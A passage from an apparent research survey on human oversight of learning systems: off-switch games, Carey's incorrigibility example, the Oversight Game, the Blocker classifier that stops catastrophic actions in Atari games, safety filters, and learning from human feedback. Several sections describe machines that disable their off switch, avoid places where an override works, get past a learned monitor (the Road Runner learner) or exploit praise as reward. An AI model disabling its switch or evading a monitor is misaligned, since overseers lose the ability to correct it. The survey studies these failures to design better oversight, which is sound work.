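This exceeds 7 only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Of the $11e$ lost to mistakes, $9e$ comes from stopping good plans and only $2e$ from allowing bad ones, because good plans are nine times as common. An overcautious judge therefore weakens the case for deferring more than a lenient one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that covers any probabilities for $U$ and separate error rates for good and bad plans.

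| Robot's choice | Good plan (90%) | Bad plan (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −4 | 6.8 |
| Defer to someone who allows half of all plans at random | +5 | −10 | 3.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the robot has a reason to wait for the human depends on how it models the human. If it models the human as a random judge, who uses the off switch with a fixed probability, waiting is never better than the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. Waiting can be better than both only if the human's decision depends on what the plan is worth.

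The robot also has to be uncertain. If the chance of a bad plan were 1 percent instead of 10, acting alone would be worth 9.7 and deferring $9.9-10.1e$, so the robot should defer only to a human who errs less than 2 percent of the time. If the robot were certain the plan was good, any chance of human error would be a reason to bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, with an imperfect human, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

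In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Deference is also not always desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

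### Objections to the off-switch result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that waiting carries no penalty and that the human is the only source of information about the plan. If asking lowered the payoff by more than 2 in the example above, the robot would do better to act alone. If the robot had a perfect test of its own, using it would be worth 9, more than asking any judge who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this second problem: a robot with another way to learn about the plan might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore concludes that deference depends on what information the machine can get elsewhere, as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated.

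A more serious problem arises if the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a risky action worth $2-52\theta$, which earns 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and loses 50 if $\theta$ is 1. Both values of $\theta$ are equally likely. A safe alternative earns 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$. The action then appears to be worth at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so no instruction from the human can change the machine's choice.

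This error causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with perfect play in all other cases, the team can earn only 1.45 to offset it. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey. If the command overrides the machine directly, a careful human can secure an average of 0.9. However, the machine may still avoid the places where the override works, if it can. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on as few assumptions as possible.

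In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a longer series of orders. They prove that the ideal robot follows every order only if the human never makes a mistake. With an imperfect human, the robot gradually learns what the human wants and eventually follows only the orders that serve it. This helps as long as the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose a car's model covers speed and safety but not motion sickness. A passenger's order to slow down on an empty road then looks like a mistake, and the car may ignore it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, while those with irrelevant extra features obeyed more. Milli and colleagues recommend richer models that err on the side of obedience.

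The human may also lack information that the machine has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the machine knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
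|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. Since each version is equally likely, this policy is worth 1 on average. The team does better if the machine runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, which raises the average to $(3-1+0+5)/4=7/4$. So a machine that shares the person's goal should sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

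If the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, can make the best machine defer less often. They also assume that asking the person doesn't lower the payoff, and they say Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the original result requires this assumption.

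*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee a machine playing the cooperative game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows everything the human has observed. Few of the operators in earlier sections would satisfy either condition.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision, and somebody has to supply the machine's starting probabilities. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025, revised 2026) turns it into a Markov game in which both players learn from experience when oversight is worthwhile. Unlike in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine does not try to learn what the human wants. Work on learning what the human wants has continued, and Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 system by Laidlaw and colleagues that assists players in the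 building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

In the Oversight Game, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action at each step. A separate learned policy decides whether to carry it out without permission ("play") or request oversight ("ask"). At the same time, the human decides whether to let the machine proceed ("trust") or check the action ("oversee"), and the two choices together determine what happens.

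| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | The proposed action | The proposed action |
| Machine asks | The proposed action | The action the human picks, or shutdown |

The human cannot override "play". If the machine doesn't ask, overseeing has no effect, even if the human can see that the action is dangerous. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. The rule gives the human much less power than a supervisor who can take the controls at any time, so safety depends on the machine asking when it should.

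Their first theorem requires a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single shared score tracks the incentives of both players. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's value equals the change in the shared score. Each player's value can therefore be written as

$$V_i=\Phi(\pi_{\text{machine}},\pi_{\text{human}})+U_i(\text{the other player's policy}),$$

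where $\Phi$ is the shared score and $U_i$ is a private part that player $i$ cannot influence.

However, the machine can influence the human's private part. For example, a consultant who charges for every answer would lose income if the machine asked less often. The "ask-burden" assumption rules out such cases by requiring that the human's private part never falls when the machine switches from asking to playing.

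Suppose the machine gains 3 by playing instead of asking in one state. The shared score must then rise by 3, and the private part of the human's score doesn't fall, so the human gains at least 3. More generally, by the first theorem, if switching from "ask" to "play" in one state doesn't make the machine worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

The theorem's result follows mostly from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem obvious because anything that helps one player helps the other equally. If the players share a reward except for private differences of up to $\kappa$ per step, Overman and Bayati prove that the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 40. The theorem also applies only to the human's value as the designer has specified it, so it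 would not correct an error like Carey's reversed sign.

The second theorem applies when both players receive the same penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, then one such pair has the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing. Neither player can lower that total by changing only its own policy without risking an unsafe action. The theorem treats safety as a strict requirement. A large enough penalty for unsafe actions can replace the requirement, but the less likely an unsafe policy is to cause harm, the larger the penalty has to be. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best pair.

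### Grids and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 by 12 grid. The pretrained policy had learned an efficient route to a goal, and they then put lava at three places along it. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When the machine asked and the simulated human oversaw, the human replaced the proposed move with a random safe one. The human therefore had to recognise lava but didn't need to know the way to the goal.

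At the start of training, the violation rate was about 15 percent, the machine asked about half the time, and the human oversaw about half the time. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 training rounds. In the end, the machine asked and the human oversaw on 28.2 percent of steps. On the remaining steps, the pretrained policy moved without oversight.

The main test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses simulated tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock without making clear which guests or for how long. In another, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but gives no amount. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a small decision process with two or three risky steps and estimated how likely each step was to cause harm.

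Two separately trained versions of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters played the machine and the human, and each received the same reward. On 30 scenarios held back from training, the average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4 over ten training runs. At risky steps, the machine asked 99.4 percent of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 percent of the time. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9 and 2.7 percent.

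If the remaining misses are independent, about 1.6 percent of tasks with two risky steps would still include a risky step without oversight. But this test can't show how well a human would catch errors, because oversight always led to a safe next step. In the off-switch example's terms, the judge's error rate was zero, so the two models only had to learn when to pay attention. Overman and Bayati say that tests with human overseers remain important future work. People may not change their behaviour the way a second model in training does.

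### Conventions that people don't share

The gap between trained partners and real ones is easiest to see in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players collect ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup. Carroll and colleagues used it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to show that learners trained with copies of themselves adopt conventions that people do not share. The copies can use any convention that solves the doorway problem, because each is always paired with a partner that has the same training. They respond to a person who follows a different convention as if that person were making mistakes.

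Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training the learner with an imitation of human play, which helps only if the imitation covers what the next person does. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) tested the published agents in a ring-shaped kitchen with a counter in the middle. The human put an ingredient on the counter for the partner to pick up, which saves both players from walking around the ring. The agent froze for about 80 percent of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. The team scored 40 when the human did all the adapting, by no longer passing ingredients and by walking clockwise as the agent did.

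Fictitious Co-Play, a later method by Strouse and colleagues, trains the learner with many partners of varying skill. About a third of them act at random, and Paleja and colleagues suspect that this teaches the learner to do everything itself. They tested this in a kitchen where mixed soups, which players can make by passing ingredients across a counter, earned more than simple ones. A pair of hand-written programs that passed ingredients scored 408, and a pair that worked separately scored 306. A learner trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 295 with its training partner, about the same as the pair that worked separately.

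### Adapting during play

An agent can also identify its partner's style and switch to a policy that suits it. Ni, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, using Team Space Fortress, a game in which one player baits a fortress into lowering its shield while the other shoots it from behind. They built nine bait policies and seven shooter policies and recorded how many fortresses each pair destroyed per minute. The best partner depended on the player's style. One shooter policy destroyed 8.2 fortresses a minute with one bait policy but only 2.1 with another. A different shooter policy destroyed 5.7 with that second bait policy.

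During a game, the adaptive agent compares the human's recent actions with the policies in the library, finds the closest match and acts as that policy's best partner. This assumes that the human will work well with the same partners as the matching policy. In games with partners that didn't adapt, teams did better the closer the human's play was to the ideal match for their partner, with correlations of 0.64 for baits and 0.83 for shooters. People also played differently with different partners, and their style could shift within a one-minute game.

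In a pilot with 22 human shooters and 25 human baits, teams with adaptive agents did slightly better than teams with the two best fixed agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adaptive agents that used the last 800 frames, about 27 seconds, tended to do better than those that used 5 or 13 seconds. A longer window gives more evidence about the person's style but makes the agent slower to detect changes in that style.

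The machine can also plan for the human to learn. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reverses the roles in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot knows the rewards from the start, while the human may have them wrong and discovers them over repeated rounds. Because the robot maximizes the total reward over all rounds, it can accept a poor result early on if the human learns something useful from it.

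### Letting people edit their partner

Paleja and colleagues also let people change the machine directly. They trained partners whose policies were short decision trees, with rules such as what to do when a pot is full. After each round, participants could view the tree, add or remove rules, and change the actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit but could not make the tree more than four decisions deep.

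Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups. The first group could edit the tree. The second had a partner that retrained itself for up to five minutes between rounds and could view the resulting tree. The third could only view a fixed tree, and the fourth played with the same tree without seeing it. The fifth played with a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens, one where a barrier forced the players to pass items and one where cooperation was optional.

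Where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree reached significantly higher best scores than the other three groups with tree partners. Scores improved significantly over the four rounds both for this group and for the group whose partner retrained itself. Viewing the tree without editing it gave no measurable benefit. In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly, and the neural network beat all four kinds of tree partner.

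Before any human played with them, the tree partners scored lower than the neural network, averaging 315 points compared with 403 in the kitchen with the barrier and 171 compared with 295 in the other. Where cooperation was optional, editing narrowed the gap enough that it was no longer statistically significant, although a comparison between groups of ten could easily miss a real difference.

Editing also suited some people much better than others. Ratings of the editing screen averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and ranged from poor to good. In the optional-cooperation kitchen, participants already familiar with decision trees improved more, but scores in every group stayed well below the 408 points that the two hand-written programs earned by passing ingredients across the counter.

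## Blocking dangerous actions during training

In Overman and Bayati's lava grid, the simulated human could replace an unsafe move only if the agent had asked for oversight. A stricter arrangement puts a person between the agent and its environment, and no action takes effect unless the person allows it.

The case for blocking dangerous actions is that a learner without prior knowledge learns to avoid a disaster only after causing one like it. Suppose a robot explores a grid by Q-learning, and stepping into lava gives a reward of −200. All its estimates start at zero, so the lava looks no worse than any other square. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first fall lowers the estimate for that step to −100. Even then, if the robot has four possible moves and picks one at random with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$, it will still step into the lava on 2.5 percent of its visits to the square beside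 it.

Designers can let the learner make its early mistakes in a simulator, or first train it to imitate a careful person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Trial without Error* (2017) that neither method is enough. For many tasks, nobody can accurately simulate how people react to a machine. A policy trained by imitation can also acquire catastrophic behaviour when reinforcement learning later adjusts it.

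### A person between the learner and the environment

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a "protocol program" that carries every signal between the learner and the environment and can consult a person before passing it on. The person can prevent harm by changing an action before it reaches the environment, and can also change the state or reward before it reaches the learner. By changing all three, the program can keep the learner in a simulator until the person judges it ready for the real world.

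These protocols are "agent-agnostic", meaning they treat the learner as a black box and work with any learning algorithm. The drawback is that the learner can't make useful queries to the person, and the person doesn't know what it has already learned or how it explores.

Abel and colleagues illustrate blocking with a grid where the goal earns +1 and lava earns −200. When the learner tries to step into the lava, the person sends no action to the environment. The learner gets back its current state and a reward of −200 or lower. It cannot tell that a person intervened, because it would receive the same signals if the environment itself penalized the move and left the learner in place. In a world this small, the program can store each blocked move in a table and block it automatically the next time. The person can leave once the learner has tried every catastrophic move once.

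The person doesn't need exact knowledge of the task. If the person's estimates of the Q-values are all within $\beta$ of the true values, the program can block every action that the person rates more than $2\beta$ below the top-rated one. This rule never blocks the best action, because the person rates that action at most $\beta$ too low and any other action at most $\beta$ too high. Every action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. With $\beta = 5$, for example, the person might rate two actions at 100 and 90. The rule just allows the second, but the true values could be 105 and 85, a gap of 20. In the lava grid, a fall is about 200 worse than the best move, so the rule would block every fall even if the person's estimates were wrong by nearly 50.

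Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the learner's policy as a whole, but their proof covers only one action at a time. Over a long run, the losses could add up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, or $400\beta$ with a discount factor of 0.99.

One experiment tested blocking on Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty whenever the paddle broke a speed limit. A program did the blocking because a person would have slowed the experiment too much. After 400,000 actions, a learner without protection performed nearly as well as a protected one, but its total return over training was about five times worse.

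### The Blocker

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, who had both worked on the agent-agnostic protocols, then joined Saunders and Sastry to test blocking with real people.

 

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions determine which actions count as catastrophic, so nobody has to define them in advance.

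At each step, the human overseer sees the state and the action that the learner proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the learner receives a penalty in place of the reward. The system records every proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it, then uses these records to train the Blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the overseer.

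Because a missed catastrophe matters far more than a needless block, Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to act even on weak evidence of danger, as long as the learner could still master the task. They also simplified the Blocker's job by having it either substitute an action that the person had fixed in advance or make the learner choose again, so it did not have to learn which safe action to substitute.

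The tests of the scheme used three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly enough for a person to check every frame. It then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker overseeing it.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With the overseer, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
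| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The learners still reached high scores in Pong and Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but the learner still died about 100 times per million frames.

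### Why penalties alone failed

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward a learner could get in an episode, but the learners never stopped causing catastrophes.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong learner that had mastered the game still attempted catastrophes while the Blocker stopped them. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

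| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while learning continued, so random choice was not the main cause. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains almost no examples of the penalty, and updates about the rest of the game can overwrite what it learned. The policy's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Without blocking, the learner had to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn the penalty. The Blocker avoids this problem because it stops changing once its training ends.

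### Why the Blocker failed in the harder game

In Road Runner, the learner could gain points by losing a life at the right moment, because it then replayed part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. The game therefore rewarded deaths that the Blocker had to prevent. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The learner had found a way to die that did not resemble the Blocker's training examples.

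Tests on held-back records could not reveal this weakness. They measure how well a classifier handles situations like those it has already seen, but a learner's behaviour changes during training and can lead it into different ones. If the learner earns points by getting past the Blocker, its random exploration also tests the Blocker for mistakes.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But the correction came after the failures, which is too late if even one failure is unacceptable. The researchers suggest bringing the overseer back for further periods as the learner's behaviour changes.

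### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person must spend overseeing the learner as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

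$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The first and last terms can't be reduced much. Saunders and colleagues put the fastest possible human judgement at about 0.1 seconds. The Blocker also needs enough examples to be reliable, and confirming its reliability takes more. If it caught all of 120 new attempts, a true miss rate of 2.5 percent would still be consistent with that result at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss, or 111 hours of oversight at Pong's rates.

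The middle term can grow enormously. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong learner had mostly stopped trying to enter the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

which is 111 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts. The rarer the catastrophes, the more safe behaviour the person has to watch for each useful example. A learner that quickly picks up what to avoid can therefore make the Blocker more expensive to train.

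Some dangers also appear only late in training. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years without a break to watch them all.

One remedy they propose is to have the learner seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, which lowers $\rho$. Another is to call the person only when the learner approaches danger or enters unfamiliar states. But the rule that calls the person must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, the same standard the Blocker failed to meet in Road Runner.

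### Harm that a last-moment block can prevent

All three games used "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a person can prevent by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, the overseer only had to move the paddle up before it entered the catastrophe zone. Preventing a lost point is harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier and the overseer would have to play well enough to recognise it.

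Blocking an action can come too late to prevent an accident, as in Abel and colleagues' example of a car with too much momentum to stop. Suppose a supervisor takes one second to react and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 2.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but 60 metres from 20 metres per second. At the higher speed, blocking the accelerator 30 metres from an obstacle would be too late, even though the car is still more than a second away from hitting it.

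The person also needs time to judge each action. An overseer in Pong needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and a robot that acts 60 times a second would take 48 actions in that time. Developers can slow down a game or a computer task, which also slows learning, but they can't pause a moving car while the person decides.

In driving simulators, a person can guard a learner at normal speed. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), a learner guarded by a human expert had about 30 safety violations in its entire training, roughly a hundredth as many as unguarded learners. The expert drove for 27 percent of the steps over nearly 50 minutes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *From Learning to Mastery*, which assigns a cost of 1 to each collision.

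| Who drove during training | Steps | Collision cost | Cost per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 74 |
| Learner with human takeovers | 50,000 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Person alone | 50,000 | 23 | 4.6 |

The total cost fell by a factor of more than 200, but much of this came from the shorter training. The cost per step fell by a factor of about 12. The person driving alone also had collisions, so imitating that person perfectly would not have prevented them all.

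### Learned filters and shields

Engineers now usually call a device like the Blocker a safety filter. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a typical filter has a monitor that measures the safety margin of a proposed action, a fallback policy, and a rule for when to intervene:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{learner}} & \text{if the safety margin exceeds a set minimum,}\\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

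Filters differ in where the monitor's knowledge comes from. A shield computes it before training from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on another lava grid, this time with slippery squares. Shields that limited the risk to 1 percent or 0.1 percent allowed only a few falls, while an unshielded learner reached a reasonable score but kept falling throughout training. Shielding removes the need for a person to watch the learner, but it requires someone to supply the model of the environment.

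Some dangers, such as a spill, are easier to recognise in a picture than to define in a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person labels a robot's camera observations as failures or not, and a safety filter learns from these labels. The filter trains inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's observations will change, so it needs little or no additional dangerous practice. Reachability analysis identifies the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter can therefore intervene before the last moment, which the Blocker's overseers never had to do.

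*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that such a filter can still allow an action that leads to failure. World models compress each observation, and a safe state and an unsafe one may get the same compressed description. The filter then has to treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one.

Human takeovers can also supply the labels. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic hand while an operator with a foot pedal took over whenever the hand was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A world model learned to predict the next takeover, and the learner received a penalty for actions that made a takeover likely. Unlike the Blocker, this system steers the learner away from danger without stopping any action.

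Late in training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 percent of steps, compared with 11.3 percent for a method that used takeovers but no world model. In later tests without takeovers, the hand picked up a Lego piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for the other method. Each result comes from a single training run with one operator, who was still taking over at the end of the drawer training.

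*FAITH* (2026) confirms that a filter can serve more than one learner, as the Pong Blocker did. New learners trained with an existing learned filter had safety rates of 99.98 and 100 percent in two environments. Performance got worse when the training did not account for the filter, because the learner failed to adapt to it.

A filter's failure rate depends on its monitor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations in two simulated tasks with a valid filter, and the learner scored at least as well as the alternatives. With an approximate filter that made errors, violations fell but did not disappear.

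### Training on real machines

Training without a catastrophe is much harder to demonstrate on a physical machine. Li and colleagues trained a real vehicle for 100,000 steps on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars, with a driver ready to take over. By 80,000 steps, it could complete its route without help. They report how often the driver took over, but not whether the vehicle hit or nearly hit anything.

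Two experiments with remote-controlled race cars measured safety throughout training, but without a person blocking actions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, started with a cautious policy from a simulator. The car had to drive around tyres to a goal, within a budget $d$ for the total safety cost of a run. It carried out the learner's action only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic estimate of the cost to come} < d,$$

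where the estimate assumes that the cautious policy takes over after this action. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, for example, an action with an estimate of 5 would go ahead, while one with an estimate of 7 would trigger the cautious policy. The estimate includes an extra charge for uncertainty, so the learner gains freedom as its model of the car improves. Across five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the safety limit throughout.

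In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) used several models of the car and required each new policy to be safe in all of them. Their car also stayed within its limit in three training runs, while a version that relied on the models' average did worse on the safety measure. They started with recordings of real driving because no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge.

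These are real machines learning under a safety limit that still permits some collisions. Vignola and colleagues measure cost as the energy lost in hitting the tyres, so a light touch can be acceptable. Their mathematical guarantee covers the expected cost of a run, which a single run can exceed. It holds only with high probability and under assumptions about the car's dynamics. A small car among tyres is also far less dangerous than a vehicle among pedestrians. Because the method learns in separate runs, somebody may still have to return the car to the start each time.

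## Learning from takeovers, corrections and feedback

When the Blocker stopped a catastrophic action, the learner received a penalty but no information about what to do instead. A supervisor who takes the controls provides more information, because the timing of the takeover indicates that something was going wrong and the supervisor's movements show one way to correct it. Methods for learning from people differ mainly in which parts of this information they use and how heavily they weight each part.

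Najar and Chetouani's definition of advice includes comments on the learner's actions (feedback), suggestions for its next action (guidance), and general information given before training, like the written rules that an early card-playing program received. Feedback can be evaluative, which rates the action, or corrective, which gives a better one. Approval therefore counts as advice in their scheme, but the table lists it separately because learning algorithms use it differently from instructions.

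| Signal | Example | What the learner can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher inserts a plug from start to finish | One way to complete the task | What to do in situations the teacher never got into |
| Correction | The teacher steers a tilted plug back over the socket | A better action in a situation the learner got into | Whether it is the best action |
| Moment of takeover | The teacher grabs the controls as the plug tilts | Recent behaviour was unacceptable | Which step caused the problem |
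| Approval or disapproval | The teacher presses a "good" or "bad" button | How good a recent action was | What would have been better |
| Advice | "Line up the pins before you push" | A rule, or the next action | How to turn the words into movements |

### Copying the teacher's corrections

A robot that only copies demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from mistakes, because skilled teachers rarely make any. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and can never recover. In a task of 100 steps, it will be off course for an average of about 37, compared with one if it could recover immediately.

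*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, introduced DAgger to provide this practice. After each round, DAgger adds the expert's actions to all the earlier examples and retrains the learner on the whole collection before it tries again. But people find it hard to name the right joystick movement without feeling its effect. *HG-DAgger* (2019), by Kelly and colleagues, therefore lets the expert take the controls and adds only the steps the expert drives to the training examples.

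Both methods treat the supervisor's action as the correct answer. If the supervisor inserts plugs slowly and fails one time in five, a policy that copies them perfectly will do the same. Further corrections can make the policy a closer copy but give it no way to outperform the supervisor.

### Praise as a reward or a judgement

People can often judge a task that they can't perform well, so a system can also learn from their approval. The simplest way is to treat praise as the reward in reinforcement learning, but this can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot is five steps from a door, and its teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the door earns about 4.9. Stepping forward and back forever earns about 50, so the robot gets more reward if it never reaches the door.

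TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), instead treats praise as a judgement of the action. It learns to predict the feedback the teacher would give each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction, without considering the feedback that later actions might bring. The robot will therefore never step back from the door to earn more praise. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent steps. However, it leaves looking ahead to the teacher, so it will choose an action that looks bad now but helps later only if the teacher praises it.

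TAMER assumes that the same action earns the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that this assumption is false. Whether people give positive or negative feedback depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

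$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose turning right is worth 10 and turning left 6. If the robot turns right half the time, its usual behaviour is worth 8, so a right turn has an advantage of +2. If it turns right 90 percent of the time, the advantage is only 0.4, and once it always turns right, the advantage is zero.

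A teacher who follows this pattern stops praising right turns once the robot has mastered them. TAMER would take the fading praise as evidence that right turns had become worse. COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the feedback $f$:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. A robot praised for turning right therefore keeps doing so when the praise stops. But the result depends on how the teacher gives feedback. Praising every acceptable action doesn't teach the robot to prefer the better ones.

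In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues let people rate a learner continuously instead of pressing a button now and then. GUIDE adds these ratings to the task's own reward, and a second network learns to imitate them so that training can continue after the person leaves. In a study with 50 participants, ten minutes of feedback raised success by up to 30 percent compared with reinforcement learning alone. GUIDE thus returns to treating feedback as reward, although the task reward gives the learner less incentive to collect praise without finishing the task. MacGlashan and colleagues' finding suggests that the second network will keep applying the standards people use for a beginner even after the learner has become more capable.

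Several robot-learning systems from 2026 get similar judgements without collecting ratings. They infer from a takeover that the supervisor preferred the corrective action to the one the robot was about to take.

### Takeovers as penalties

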